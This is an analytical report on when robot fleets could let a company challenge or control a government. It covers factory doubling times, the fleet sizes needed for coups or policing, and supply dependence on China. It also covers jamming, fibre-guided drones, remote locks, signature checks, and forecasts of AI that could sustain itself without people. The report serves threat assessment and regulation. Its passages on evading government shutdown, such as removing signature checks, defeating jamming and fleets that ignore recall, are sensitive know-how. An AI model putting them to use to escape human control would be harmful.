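The note predicts that AI will first direct human workers, for instance by watching through sensors and advising them in real time. More productive workers, better-run companies and people moving from office jobs to manual ones might together raise physical output about tenfold. Robots would then gradually replace the workers until factories run without people. A network of factories would make the parts, the machines that make the parts, and the machines that make those machines, so the network could grow by itself even if no single robot could copy itself. The note suggests that robots could eventually build extremely small machines that multiply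 within days or weeks.

The speed of the automated factories depends on how long they take to produce their own value in new equipment:

doubling time = value of the equipment and buildings ÷ value they produce each year

American manufacturing produces a little under half the value of its physical capital each year, so the formula gives a doubling time of about two years. Forethought shortens this to a year or less because automated plants could run day and night and AI could manage them better. A second estimate is based on how soon a robot would pay for itself. A robot that cost $100,000 and did $240,000 worth of work a year would do so in five months. Adding the cost of building new factories, and the extra cost of building them quickly, raises the estimate to between one and two years, and cheap AI engineers lower it to about one. Elsewhere the note gives a figure of "a few years". The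 world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

The calculation is simple and leaves out a lot. Manufacturing depends on mines, power stations and transport, which would have to grow too, and many existing factories make things like food and clothes that don't help build robots. The second estimate also assumes that robots can do every manual job as well as people.

Even if robots that build robots could double their number every year, the fleet would grow slowly at first. A company with 10,000 of them would need more than three years to reach 100,000, whereas the Fremont line could make that many in five weeks if it ever reached Musk's goal of 20,000 a week. Robots that build robots would help a company more by replacing the people who could stop its fleet from growing than by speeding up that growth.

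Today's factories are a long way from this. People still build and maintain the production lines and do much of the fiddly work. Some humanoids work in the supply chain. AgiBot's robots load machines and help with assembly at partners including Joyson, a Chinese parts maker that Tesla has also approved as a supplier for Optimus. It isn't clear that they handle any robot parts there, and even if they do, Joyson still needs its human workers.

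### From yearly output to a standing fleet

The number of robots in existence depends on how long they last:

standing fleet = robots made each year × years of service

Todd assumes each robot works around the clock for three years, which is optimistic for now, given Tesla's trouble making Optimus durable. The formula also assumes steady output. If production doubled every year, the robots built in the last three years would total only 1.75 times the latest year's output, rather than three times, because fewer were built in the earlier years.

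A fleet of 131,000, enough to keep 100,000 robots on duty in a country of five million, would need about 44,000 new robots a year to replace worn-out ones, not counting combat losses. Worldwide humanoid shipments in 2025 and the first nine months of 2026 totaled little more than 50,000, too few to cover those replacements over the same period.

A few hundred robots might be enough to hold a single site against a county's police, and AgiBot shipped about 320 a week in the first half of 2026. In ten weeks it shipped more than 3,000, which is about the number of soldiers in the few battalions that have sometimes been enough for a coup. A company can already make enough humanoids for the two smaller kinds of rivalry, but no one has shown that these robots, which mostly greet visitors, could do a soldier's job.

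A regulator could measure this threshold from a company's records. The regulator would need to know how many working robots of each model the company completes each month, and how many months it could keep producing them if outside suppliers stopped delivering. The second figure matters because a government would try to cut off supplies as soon as a conflict began.

### Who would command the robots

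World output counts robots regardless of who controls them. If the world made 3 million humanoids a year and each lasted three years, there would be 9 million at a time. Allowing for charging and breakdowns, that would be about enough to control the United States at the force density used in Malaya, but only if one company commanded all of them.

In practice, many companies share the market. Counterpoint credits AgiBot with 28.8 per cent of shipments in the third quarter of 2026, Unitree with 26.1 and UBTECH with 19.8. If the largest maker kept its share, it would have built 2.6 million of those 9 million robots. Its rivals would have built the rest, and a government could hire those companies to help it.

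Most makers also sell their robots. AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 at the theme parks of the Chinese company Chimelong by the end of 2026, but the parks' staff charge them and can switch them off. Many of Unitree's customers are researchers and developers who write their own software. As with drones, a hostile update might never reach some of the robots, and the maker could probably try only once, because owners would disconnect their robots when they heard about it. Even a robot the maker did take over would be unarmed, in a shop or laboratory far from where the company needed it, and dependent on a charger the company didn't control.

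A company that keeps its robots avoids these problems. Waymo already runs its driverless cars this way, and Tesla plans something similar for its first humanoids. Musk wants 10,000 to 20,000 of them in an "Optimus Academy" to practise tasks and collect training data. If Fremont reached full capacity before Tesla began selling many robots, the company could own several hundred thousand within months. Renting robots out would have a similar effect, because the maker would still own them and could control their software.

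Regulators who look only at sales would miss such a fleet. The robots would appear in production figures, which Tesla does not publish, but not in shipments.

### Dependence on China and its government

Even a Western company with its own factory would depend on parts from abroad. Denain and Rivière describe clusters in China where suppliers, robot makers and customers are close together and can improve a part much faster than the established Japanese gear makers. Local parts help make Chinese robots at least 20 per cent cheaper than foreign ones, according to Morgan Stanley. Tesla has approved three Chinese companies, Tuopu, Joyson and Sanhua, to mass-produce parts for Optimus.

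This gives two governments a way to stop the company. China could refuse to export the parts, and the company's own government could seize them at the port. A large stockpile would delay the shortage, but several years' worth of gears would be expensive and hard to hide. Making the parts at home is a more lasting solution, and Tesla is trying it. On a July 2026 earnings call, according to AllMind AI's transcript, Musk said that Optimus had no supply chain to draw on and that Tesla had brought a "tremendous amount" of the work in-house. Musk described this as a necessity, and it makes commercial sense, but making the parts at home would also remove one of the strongest outside checks on a company's fleet.

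Chinese makers have the parts but much less freedom from their government. In 2025 they received orders worth more than 2 billion yuan (about $295 million), many of them from state-owned companies, and the Communist Party's plan for 2026 to 2030 promotes humanoids. The state has also shown it will restrain even the largest private firms. In 2020 it halted the share sale of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to begin. A robot maker that seemed to be building a private army would probably lose its managers and factories long before it became a threat.

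The companies best placed to make millions of humanoids are therefore among the least likely to use them against their own government. Critch and Tsimerman make a similar assumption in their civil-war scenario. But a maker's dependence on Beijing could endanger the countries that buy its robots. If the Chinese government ordered a company to disable or misuse robots abroad through a software update, the company might be unable to refuse.

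## Working under jamming and lost communications

An order to disable or redirect a robot works only if the robot receives it, and most commercial robots get their orders by radio. A government that wanted to stop a corporate fleet could therefore try to cut its radio links before sending anyone in. How well this would work depends on what the robots need to receive from outside to keep operating.

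### What a robot receives by radio

A commercial robot may use up to five kinds of radio signal, and each has at least a partial substitute.

| What arrives by radio | What happens when it stops | What can replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite position | A robot outdoors gradually loses track of where it is | Cameras with stored maps, inertial sensors |
| An operator's commands | A teleoperated robot stops, crashes or returns to its starting point | The robot's own software, or an optical-fibre cable |
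| Help from AI models in a data centre | The robot can still move but copes worse with surprises | A smaller model on the robot, or a computer on site |
| Messages from other robots | Robots repeat one another's work, get in the way or leave gaps | Short-range links, or rules set beforehand |
| Software updates | Nothing at first, but errors remain | A cable at the charging dock |

Satellite navigation is the easiest of these to disrupt. A receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from satellites about 20,000 kilometres away, and the signals are extremely faint when they reach the ground. They barely penetrate buildings, so indoor robots already have to navigate by other means.

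Inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation, need no outside signal, but their errors accumulate. If a sensor misjudges acceleration by a constant amount *b*, the robot's estimate of its position after *t* seconds is wrong by:

error = ½ × *b* × *t*²

If *b* is 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of the pull of gravity, the error is half a metre after ten seconds, 18 metres after a minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten minutes.

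Cameras can correct this drift. Software tracks how fixed objects move across the image to work out how far the robot has travelled, and can also match the view to a stored map. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 report from the American think tank CSIS, describes a drone by the American maker Skydio that uses six wide-angle cameras to navigate without satellites at heights of up to 300 metres. The company's earlier software worked only up to 30 metres, because the ground shows too little detail from higher up. Cameras do worse in smoke, fog and darkness, and a stored map becomes unreliable when somebody barricades a street.

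Spoofing can do more harm than noise. Software can easily detect that a satellite signal has vanished, but a convincing false signal may lead a robot far off course without triggering an alarm. A robot that also navigates by camera has a second estimate of its position and can ignore the satellites when the two disagree.

A robot that loses its connection can also lose its most capable software, because the strongest general AI models, such as GPT-6 Astra, run in data centres. A vision-language-action model can be small enough to run on the robot's own computer, and XPENG says its humanoid already works this way. A fleet cut off from its data centre would probably keep its practised skills but lose much of its ability to plan around surprises. A company holding a single site could avoid this by putting its own servers inside the fence.

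Losing updates would matter only in a longer conflict. According to CSIS, software that recognises targets needs constant retraining because opponents change their decoys and camouflage. Robots that had received no updates for months might keep making a mistake that their opponent had learned to exploit.

An inspector could test for this threshold by measuring how much work a fleet completes in three ordinary days, and then in three days with every outside link cut and a transmitter broadcasting noise on the robots' own channels and false satellite signals. The trial would need a military range or a shielded hall so that the interference didn't affect anyone else. A reasonable standard would be 90 per cent of normal output. A fleet that needed no remote operators could still fail this test if its robots relied on satellites or a data centre.

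### How strong a jammer has to be

To jam a drone, an opponent finds the frequencies its operator uses and broadcasts a stronger signal on them, as Ukrainska Pravda's *A shield against FPV drones* (2025) explains. What matters is how strong each signal is when it reaches the robot:

jamming-to-signal ratio = (jammer power ÷ transmitter power) × (transmitter distance ÷ jammer distance)²

Both distances are measured to the robot's receiver. They are squared because a radio signal spreads out as it travels, so it is a quarter as strong at twice the distance. Suppose a 1-watt controller is 5 kilometres from a drone and a 10-watt jammer is 500 metres from it. The ratio is (10 ÷ 1) × (5,000 ÷ 500)² = 10 × 100, or 1,000 to 1. The factor of 10 comes from the jammer's greater power and the factor of 100 from its shorter distance to the drone.

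The formula assumes that both transmitters use the same band, nothing stands between them and the robot, and the antennas are equally good in both directions. Engineers try to make these assumptions false. If a controller hops unpredictably among 100 channels, a jammer that covers them all can put only a hundredth of its power into each, and the ratio in the example falls to 10 to 1. Hills and buildings can weaken either signal. An antenna with several elements can cancel noise from particular directions.

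Distance favours a company defending a site, but robots that take their orders from far away are much easier to cut off. If the transmitter is 50 metres from the robot and the same jammer is 500 metres away, the ratio is 10 × (50 ÷ 500)², or 0.1, so the company's signal is ten times stronger than the noise. The government would need a 100-watt jammer to match it. An army can easily bring that much power or far more, but the company can respond with more transmitters or cables.

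### Jamming in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine provides by far the most evidence on robots under jamming, because both armies use huge numbers of drones and constantly jam each other. Most are small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers using video from the drone's camera. In 2024 a Ukrainian official told Reuters, according to The Christian Science Monitor, that most units hit their targets with 30 to 50 per cent of these drones, and new pilots with as few as 10 per cent. He said jamming was the main problem.

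Frontline operators gave CSIS an even lower figure of 10 to 15 per cent for most small, cheap drones, and 30 to 50 per cent for highly skilled pilots. Jamming does not explain all the failures, because hills can also block the signal, targets move, and video can arrive two or three seconds late. The difference between skilled and ordinary pilots also suggests that many drones miss because of human error.

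Expensive weapons have also become less effective. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* relays a report by RUSI, a British defence think tank, on American GMLRS guided rockets. According to Ukraine's armed forces, the share that hit fell from nearly 70 per cent in 2022 to about 30 per cent in 2023 and 2024, and often to about 8 per cent in 2025. Jamming of the rockets' satellite navigation accounts for only part of the decline, because Russia also got better at shooting them down.

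Better antennas can reverse such losses. UA.News' *Russian KABs have become more accurate* summarises a study by the Ukrainian outlet Texty.org.ua of the guided bombs that Russian aircraft drop. The bombs' satellite receivers used to have four antenna elements and now often have 16, which lets them cancel noise from many directions at once. In one area in 2025, bombs hit the tree lines where troops shelter only 1.3 times as often as random bombing would. In another area in 2026, they hit them about two to 3.5 times as often. The two areas could differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that the antennas improved accuracy, but soldiers also noticed that the bombs had become more accurate.

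Drone makers have mostly responded to jamming by changing frequencies. *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy's study for the Australian Army Research Centre, draws on interviews with 38 people, many of them Ukrainian soldiers and drone makers. In 2023, most FPV drones used two bands, at 868 and 915 megahertz. By 2025, they were spread between about 300 and 1,200 megahertz, and the front had too few jammers to cover the whole range.

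Some drones now carry a SIM card and receive their commands over Ukraine's ordinary mobile networks. This could be particularly useful to a company in conflict with its own government. The government could order the networks to shut down, but then citizens couldn't call an ambulance, and many officials would lose phone service.

Jamming also disrupts its users' own equipment. The commander of Ukraine's drone forces told CSIS that Ukrainian jammers often disrupt Ukrainian drones. Police and soldiers who jammed a corporate fleet in a capital could have the same problem, and the millions of civilian devices nearby would make it harder.

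A government also could not jam a whole country at once. CSIS describes portable Russian jammers that protect an area only 200 to 300 metres across in each direction, and much larger ones that need powerful generators. Jammers are easy to find because they have to transmit. RUSI notes that Russia's Rubicon units hunt Ukrainian jammers and drone operators. A corporate fleet could do the same, but destroying army equipment would give the government a strong reason to respond with missiles and aircraft.

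### Drones on a cable

Both armies now also fly drones that trail an optical fibre about as thin as a hair. The fibre unwinds from a spool on the drone and carries the pilot's commands and the camera's video as light, so a radio jammer has no effect on the link. The drone can also fly behind a hill or into a basement, where it would lose a radio signal.

A Ukrainian radio expert documented the first Russian examples in March 2024, according to Molloy, and Ukrainian engineers copied them within a week. By January 2026, the typical range was 15 to 25 kilometres. Some drones have since reached 40 to 50 kilometres, and Russia is reportedly working on a range of 65 kilometres.

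These drones were especially effective in Russia's Kursk region, where Ukrainian troops depended on a few supply roads. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says they contributed to Ukraine losing 25 per cent more vehicles there than Russia did. Non-state groups can use the technology too. Rebels in Mali have used fibre-guided drones, according to Euromaidan Press (2025), and RUSI's *Fibre-optic drones reshaped the war in Ukraine* (2026) reports that Hezbollah has adopted them.

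Yet fibre-guided drones are still a minority of those at the front. A Ukrainian officer quoted in Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026) put their share at no more than 15 per cent. Ukraine's former defence minister said the army had received 352,000 of them since July 2025, or about 59,000 a month if they arrived over six months. Molloy puts Ukraine's production of all FPV drones in 2025 at 4.5 million, or 375,000 a month, so about one in six would be fibre-guided. The maker of one Russian model claims an output of 50,000 a month. All these numbers come from people with an interest in them, though the two Ukrainian estimates roughly agree.

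The cable has serious drawbacks. A spool weighs more than a kilogram, which leaves less capacity for explosives or batteries, and workers can ruin it by winding the fibre unevenly. Ukrainian soldiers told Ukrainska Pravda that they had risked their lives to fetch drones that turned out to be defective. In woodland the fibre snags on trees, so pilots have to fly slowly, and soldiers on the ground have shot some of the drones down with shotguns. Other drones can cut the fibre by flying across it, so most systems have a backup radio, according to Euromaidan Press.

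A company could use cables most easily at a fixed site, where it could lay them underground to gun mounts, cameras and charging docks before any conflict began. Cables would not work for robots that had to search thousands of homes. Cables also protect only the connection between the robot and its operator, so a fibre-guided drone still needs a pilot, who can refuse to fly it.

### Guidance without a pilot

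Software on the drone can let it operate without a link, at least for a while. In the most common system in Ukraine, the pilot flies towards the target, identifies it on the screen and flips a switch. A small computer on the drone then follows the target in the camera image and steers the drone. Recognition software can lock on to a vehicle from about a kilometre away in combat, well outside the 200 to 300 metres that a portable jammer covers. If the drone meets jamming earlier, some models can hold their height, speed and direction until they are through it.

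CSIS reports that such guidance raises the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, so one or two drones can do what used to take eight or nine. One Ukrainian company sells its guidance module, which includes a camera and computer, for $50 to $100.

These hit rates come from Ukrainian officers and companies, not a controlled test. Several of these sources agreed on the rates, but many want to buy or sell the equipment. The higher rate may also exclude drones that jamming brought down before the pilot could lock on to a target. The improvement would be smaller for the best pilots, who already hit with 30 to 50 per cent of their drones, but even doubling their success would be a large gain for $100.

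Few drones had this technology when CSIS made its estimate. Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features in 2024, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly 2 million it acquired that year. The share has probably grown a lot since, because the modules are cheap and their makers have had two more years of war to improve them.

The guidance also falls well short of replacing a pilot. It usually hits a tank but not a chosen weak point on it. Bad weather, camouflage and fast targets can defeat it. Ukraine's long-range drones can follow a planned route of more than 1,000 points by comparing the ground with stored images, but for the Lyutyi, one of the most successful models, a human operator mostly flies the last stretch. CSIS found that Ukrainian companies had barely begun to adapt autonomous navigation to ground robots, which have to deal with mud, ditches and rubble.

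In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, similarly concluded that drones with machine learning still needed an operator to identify targets and generally needed some communication. A drone that locks on from one kilometre away at 60 kilometres an hour flies on its own for about a minute. A robot that guards a gate under jamming has to decide who may pass and who is a threat for weeks without being able to get help. The war in Ukraine therefore provides good evidence that cheap machines can finish an attack under jamming, but hardly any evidence that they could police a city under the same conditions.

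### Civilian fleets that stop when the link fails

Military engineers try to keep a drone flying when it loses its link, whereas civilian companies usually want their machines to stop. Philip Koopman told Fortune that driverless cars generally stop when their software is unsure. Many commercial drones that lose their link land or fly back to where they took off. This is usually the safest choice for a taxi or a delivery drone, but it would let an opponent stop the fleet by jamming it.

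Something like this may have happened by accident in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026. At least 100 robotaxis belonging to the technology company Baidu stopped in traffic, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Some passengers reportedly stayed inside for almost two hours, partly because they were afraid to step out among moving cars. Other vehicles rear-ended some of the stopped cars, but nobody was hurt.

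The police blamed a "system failure" without saying what had failed. The 凤凰网科技 column *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) states that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud computers, which triggered a rule to stop where they were. In FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), one passenger said customer service had told him about a network fault. The explanation is plausible, but Baidu had not published the cause by early September. By then it had resumed service only in some outer districts, after a suspension of about four months.

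A power cut can also disrupt communications. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) points out that the December 2025 blackout in San Francisco knocked out mobile networks, so robotaxis that needed help may have had trouble requesting it. A government that cut power around a company's site could therefore weaken the robots' communications as well as stop their chargers.

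Regulators are pushing civilian companies away from simply stopping vehicles when the connection fails. A mandatory Chinese safety standard, whose final draft was ready in June 2026, would require a driverless car's own computer to handle the situation when the connection is unstable or remote assistance fails. This makes sense, since a hundred cars standing on a ring road are dangerous. But a car that can drive itself to a safe place without a connection is also harder for the police to stop by jamming, so the rule brings civilian fleets closer to the threshold.

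Whether a robot stops when it loses its link is partly the company's choice, as is whether it asks for remote help. If the robots can already work without a link, the company can remove the instruction to stop with a single update, so inspectors should test what the robots can do with that instruction switched off.

### Other ways to disable robots

A government could also try to disable the fleet through its own controls. Many connected machines have a remote lock against theft. In 2022, Russian troops took combine harvesters from a dealership in occupied Melitopol, but the machines would not start when they reached Chechnya because somebody had locked them remotely. A court could order a robot maker to use such a lock, or the police could seize the computers that send the command.

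Robots can reject forged commands by checking that each command has a valid digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. Whoever holds the key therefore commands the fleet. A chief executive who planned to defy the government could keep the key to himself or remove the check altogether. The government could rely on the check only if it were built into hardware that the company couldn't easily change and strongly protected against criminals and foreign states.

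Commercial robots often have weak security. In 2025, researchers disclosed a flaw in several Unitree models, including the G1, that could give a person within Bluetooth range full control. A compromised robot could infect others nearby. When thousands of robots run the same software, a single flaw may expose all of them. However, a government can't count on finding such a flaw when it needs one, and the company might fix it first. Turning off a robot's radios makes it much harder to hack but also prevents it from receiving the fix.

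High-power microwave weapons work even against autonomous robots that receive nothing by radio. They send out a burst of energy strong enough to create currents in a machine's wiring, which can reset its electronics or burn them out. The British government said in 2025 that one such weapon had brought down more than 100 drones in trials and could reach targets up to a kilometre away. Metal shielding protects against these weapons, but it adds weight, and a robot's many openings for cameras and moving joints can let the energy in.

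These weapons are still scarce. Their range is short because their energy, like a jammer's signal, spreads out with distance. They can also damage any other electronics in the beam. They would be more useful for protecting a parliament from a swarm of drones than for clearing robots from a residential neighbourhood.

### Losing the power to recall the fleet

If a company makes its robots ignore every outside signal, the government can't switch them off by radio, but the company also loses the ability to control them remotely. During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo ordered its cars to pull over and then brought them back to their depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive. It could do this only because most of the cars could still receive its commands.

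Robots that kept following their last orders after losing contact would be dangerous for the company as well as for everyone else. Robots mistakenly ordered to block a road would keep blocking it when an ambulance came. If the chief executive reached an agreement with the government, robots that had not heard of it might go on fighting, and the soldiers facing them would conclude that he had broken his word. A government would also have little reason to negotiate with someone who couldn't call off his own machines. The company would have one advantage, which is that the government couldn't end the conflict by arresting the chief executive and making him order the robots to stop.

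The company could try to limit the danger by making orders expire. For example, robots might stop work after 24 hours unless they received a signed order to continue. But then a government could stop the fleet by jamming it for a day. Orders that lasted longer would force the government to keep jamming for longer, but they would also let a mistake continue for longer.

Sending orders while robots charge is a better compromise. A robot that works for four hours and then connects to a dock can receive new orders by cable, so it needs no radio and its owner never has to wait much longer than four hours to recall it. At a single site, the company could run its own cables between the docks and a control room. Across a country, it would need thousands of docks, most of them connected through public networks that the government could shut down. Soldiers who captured a dock could also wait there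 for the robots to come back.

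## When each threshold might be crossed

Forecasters have published many estimates of humanoid shipments, and a few of when robots will be able to assemble things without help. There seem to be no public forecasts of when robots will repair one another or keep working for weeks under jamming. According to *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics*, almost nobody studies what robotics findings mean for catastrophic risk or for machines' ability to sustain themselves.

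### Who has forecast what

The most specific forecasts of dexterity come from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions into a community estimate. Epoch AI launched a series of robotics questions there in April 2026. Two older questions concern the price of a robot that learns from video (Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning …*) and sales of household robots (Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024)).

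Banks and market-research firms mostly forecast shipments. Fortune (2026) reports Bank of America's forecasts, *Humanoid robot revenue to reach $15bn by 2035* (Controls, Drives & Automation, 2026) reports Interact Analysis's, and the electronics trade site I-Connect007 reports Berg Insight's.

A few individuals have also made dated predictions. Rodney Brooks made a long list in January 2018, reviewed it in the summer of 2026 in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, and added a prediction about humanoids in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation in the magazine Asterisk, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debated when AI could sustain itself without people.

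| Threshold | Forecaster | Forecast | Date or probability | Number of forecasters | Condition | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dexterity | Metaculus | "commercially available robots" can "build IKEA furniture on their own" | 21 November 2029 | 32 | None | October 2026 |
| Dexterity | Metaculus | The same robots can "build a personal computer on their own" | 12 February 2030 | 23 | None | October 2026 |
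| Dexterity | Metaculus | "general-purpose robots" can "build a small house on their own" | August 2032 | 16 | None | October 2026 |
| Dexterity | Metaculus | A "general-purpose robot capable of learning new tasks via video" costs under $20,000 before 2030 | 74% | 112 | None | July 2026 |
| Dexterity | Brooks | "Dexterous robot hands generally available" | Between 2030 and 2040 | 1 | None | January 2018 |
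| Dexterity | Brooks | "Deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands" | Beyond 2036 | 1 | None | March 2025 |
| No remote operators | Brooks | Driverless taxis in "50 of the 100 biggest US cities" | Not before 2028 | 1 | Remote help now allowed | January 2018 |
| Self-charging and self-repair | None known | | | | | |
| Mass manufacture | Smart Analytics Global, in TechNode | 500,000 humanoids shipped a year | 2030 | 1 firm | None | 2026 |
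| Mass manufacture | Bank of America, in Fortune | 1.2 million humanoids shipped a year | 2030 | 1 bank | None | March 2026 |
| Mass manufacture | Omdia, in Chan | Shipments of "advanced robots could surpass 1 million units" a year | Early 2030s | 1 firm | None | June 2026 |
| Mass manufacture | Interact Analysis, in Controls, Drives & Automation | More than 700,000 humanoids shipped a year | 2035 | 1 firm | None | May 2026 |
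| Mass manufacture | Berg Insight, in I-Connect007 | 26 million humanoids shipped a year | 2040 | 1 firm | None | Undated |
| Mass manufacture | Metaculus | Humanoids "cumulatively sold globally for performing domestic tasks before 2031" | 3.47 million | 23 | None | October 2025 |
| Mass manufacture | Denain and Rivière | 5–10 million humanoids a year, as a "more ambitious" case | End of 2030 | 2 | Demand surges at the end of 2027 | April 2026 |
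| Operation under jamming | None known | | | | | |
| Several at once | Cotra | AI could sustain itself and grow if all humans died | About 50% within 10 years | 1 | None | Undated |
| Several at once | Lee | The same | Under 10% within 20 years; median 50 years | 1 | None | Undated |

### Dexterity by 2030 or after 2036

Metaculus forecasters expect robots to assemble furniture and computers around 2030. That would be fast progress, since Epoch AI classed furniture assembly as early research in February 2026. But a robot could do either task and still fail the strict test of dexterity, because a company could train it intensively on that task alone. Building a house involves much more varied work, so the August 2032 estimate for that is probably a better guide to when robots will cross the threshold, though it comes from only 16 people.

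Forecasts from small crowds can also shift a lot for no obvious reason. In June 2026, Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* had an estimate of August 2030 from 19 forecasters. Four months later, with four more forecasters, the estimate had moved six months earlier. Forecasts for the number of household humanoids varied widely in November 2024, when the middle half ranged from 1.6 million to 11.3 million.

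More forecasters have answered the price question, and their probability rose from 45 per cent in October 2025 to 74 per cent in July 2026. Price is hardly an obstacle now, because Unitree's G1 costs $13,500. The forecast depends mainly on what counts as learning a new task from video, and a robot could learn simple tasks that way long before it could search a house.

Brooks and the Metaculus forecasters could both be right, although he sounds far more pessimistic. A robot with simple grippers might assemble a bookcase in 2029 and still be pathetic compared with a human hand at finding keys in a pocket. His own two predictions are also consistent, but if "dexterous" means anything close to human, such hands would have to arrive in the short period between 2037 and 2040. He added "I hope!" to the later date. *Robotics and Embodied Intelligence*, from GESDA, a Geneva foundation that tries to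 anticipate scientific advances, likewise puts major breakthroughs in robot hardware about 15 years away.

Robots therefore seem unlikely to pass the strict dexterity test before the early 2030s unless AI research accelerates greatly. They could take much longer if the test included work that depends on touch.

### Shipments in 2030

Humanoid shipments recently doubled about every six months, but market forecasters expect much slower growth. TechNode gives forecasts of 60,000 for 2026 and 500,000 for 2030, which implies a doubling every 16 months. Bank of America forecasts growth from 90,000 to 1.2 million over the same period, a doubling every 13 months.

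There is good reason to expect growth in humanoid robot production to slow. Interact Analysis' *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025 but commercial deployments remain limited* puts production at fewer than 2,000 robots in 2024 and more than 20,000 in 2025, and most of those went to research, data collection and similar uses. Buyers such as laboratories and theme parks can easily support tenfold growth from 2,000 robots, but tenfold growth from 200,000 would require customers who buy robots to do useful work. Interact Analysis doesn't expect the commercial turning point until 2032, and McKinsey's *The age of thinking machines* places most of the growth in robotics between 2035 and 2040.

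These forecasts give rough dates for when one maker could have built a large enough fleet. Keeping 100,000 robots on duty in a country of five million would take about 131,000 robots. The dates assume that shipments grow at a steady rate, each robot lasts three years, and the largest maker has 28.8 per cent of the market, as AgiBot did in the third quarter of 2026. On Bank of America's numbers, that maker would have built 131,000 working robots by the end of 2028. On the numbers in TechNode, it would take until the end of 2029, and on Interact Analysis's, until the early 2030s. A country of 50 million would require 1.3 million robots, which no maker would reach by 2030 on any market forecast in the table. Most makers also sell their robots, so the largest maker would probably control far fewer than it had built.

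The forecasts conflict. Bank of America's forecast adds up to about 2.4 million humanoids of every kind from 2026 to 2030, while Metaculus forecasters expected sales of 3.47 million for housework alone before 2031, so at least one of these forecasts must be badly wrong.

I-Connect007 reports that Berg Insight's forecast starts from 16,000 in 2026, but even the lowest count of shipments had passed that number by June. The 16,000 is probably the figure for 2025, because growing from 16,000 to 26 million at the stated 63.7 per cent a year takes 15 years. Fifteen years of such growth is a bold assumption whichever starting year is correct.

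Musk's goal of 20,000 Optimus robots a week would have Tesla alone making about a million a year, a number Omdia doesn't expect the whole industry to ship until the early 2030s. His record gives little reason to rely on the goal. Tesla fell far short of the 10,000 robots he predicted for 2025, and he now expects no deliveries to outside customers until about the end of 2027. He also has a personal stake in optimism, since his pay deal reportedly does not pay out in full until Tesla has sold a million humanoids (Cone and McLoughlin, 2025, *Are humanoid robots creepy?*).

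Much higher output would probably require a political decision or a sudden jump in what robots can do. A Metaculus forecast, based on only 21 people's answers, gives a 60 per cent chance that some organisation or state will launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031. Such a project could create the surge in demand that Denain and Rivière assume in their estimates.

### Fleets without operators

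Brooks's forecast for driverless taxis shows how much a predicted date depends on what counts as driverless. In 2018 he meant cars that drove themselves without human help. He argues that Waymo's cars don't meet that standard because they rely on customer agents, remote staff who send the cars commands, and gig workers who close doors. He now counts cars with remote assistance, but still thinks driverless taxis can't reach 50 cities before 2028. Waymo served five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so it would have to grow fivefold in 2027 to reach 50.

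Yet Brooks still considers another prediction unresolved, that no major American city will have driverless taxis with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even though many of Waymo's passengers would say they already use such a service.

Neither prediction gives a date for the threshold itself, which is a week of normal work with no remote help. Brooks has identified the right number to watch, the rate at which people intervene, but robotaxi companies refuse to publish it, so forecasts of it would be hard to check.

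By contrast, he says, mobile robots from his own company, Robust AI, work in warehouses and factories without remote operators. If that is right, some fleets have passed this threshold in a narrow setting, although nearby workers can take hold of a robot and redirect it. A general-purpose fleet in a hostile city would probably pass it years after the first robot with adequate dexterity appears, since rare problems usually take longest to fix. Lee recalls that Waymo's software could handle 99 per cent of cases a decade ago, and that nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99 per cent.

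### Cotra and Lee on AI without people

Self-sufficient AI would combine four of the five thresholds. Cotra, who works at METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, uses the term for AI systems with enough robots, mines, power plants and chip factories to maintain themselves and keep growing in number if every human died. She thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee, who writes Understanding AI, thinks 20 years is the earliest plausible date and puts the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20 per cent.

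Cotra and Lee disagree first about why today's humanoids are so little use. Cotra suspects that their software limits them more than their bodies do. Companies already make humanoids by the thousand, so good enough software would have many bodies to control. Lee thinks the bodies are also far from adequate, because their hands lack a human sense of touch and the robots wear out. Even with good software, a robot whose elbow motor fails after a week will not pay for itself.

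Lee expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to get from a humanoid that can do everything a person can to hundreds of millions of cheap, durable ones. His favourite evidence is a much simpler machine, Starship's delivery robot, a box on wheels that carries lunch at four miles an hour. Six years before the conversation, he saw these robots and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. They worked well and needed no breakthrough. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere, perhaps because of repairs, human labour and thin profits.

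Lee and Cotra also disagree about the last few per cent of the work. Lee expects specialised machines to take over 95 to 99 per cent of many jobs while people carry parts, unload trucks and fix breakdowns. This remaining work is scattered across many sites, so a mine in Chile would still need someone in Chile for the 1 per cent its machines can't do. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over such work, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time from very broad training.

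Lee also worries about knowledge that nobody has written down. He thinks that if every semiconductor worker disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks. Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI on those workers' tasks, because that is profitable, and that a capable enough system could work out the rest by trial and error.

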